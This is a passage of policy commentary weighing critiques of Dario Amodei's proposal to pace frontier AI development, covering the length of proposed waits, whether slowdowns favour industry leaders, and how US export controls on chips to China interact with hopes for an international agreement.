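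Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait that Amodei offers absurdly short. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and says Amodei is offering to slow to 85 when he should stop the car. Häggström supposes that six more generations of models might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely dangerous systems. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while six of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, which is at least close to the year or two that Amodei says would be useful. Even the longer total overstates the delay, because a company could keep improving its methods with older models while it waited.

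The fog comparison assumes that stopping is safe, which Bostrom denies, and that nobody else is driving. But Häggström is right that Anthropic's measures are far too small to gain the time its chief executive asks for. Amodei calls the 14 days a first step, which would be a good defence if Anthropic had said what it hoped to find in that time and what result would make it wait longer. Under the reversal test, the company should also be able to explain why a six-week delay is better than three weeks or twelve.

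### Who gains from a slower race

Some critics think the purpose of pacing is to protect whoever is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that competition for money makes AI more dangerous, and wants regulation. But he objects to letting the industry police itself, and points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed to slow everyone down. Amodei does say that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work without giving up commercial advantage.

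Whether a slowdown favours the leader depends on its form. If every company had to stop where it was, the leader would keep its lead. If a rule applied only above a threshold of capability, the leader would reach the threshold first and have to wait while the others caught up. Amodei's proposed law would exempt smaller companies, so it mostly resembles the threshold rule. It would still help the few companies already at the frontier if the cost of tests and evaluators discouraged newcomers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic speeds up the whole race by staying in front, and that the safety standards it sets for others are woefully inadequate. He nevertheless supports much of the proposed law, including Amodei's insistence that companies that comply should remain liable for the harm they cause.

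The charge that pacing protects the American position is harder to answer, because Amodei accepts part of it. He wants to slow down without losing the United States' lead, so he supports limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and measures against stealing or copying American models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called his September plan an attempt to uphold Washington's "monopolistic hegemony", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. President Trump rejected a slowdown for the opposite reason, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

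The two parts of Amodei's plan work against each other. Export controls hold China back, so American developers could pause for longer on their own without losing their lead. But the controls also give China a reason to distrust any agreement to slow down, and to build its own chips and data centres where American inspectors can't see them. The controls may be worth these drawbacks if a pause of several months is enough. But if safety research turns out to need several years, no American lead is likely to last that long, and the United States would need the agreement that the controls have made harder to reach.
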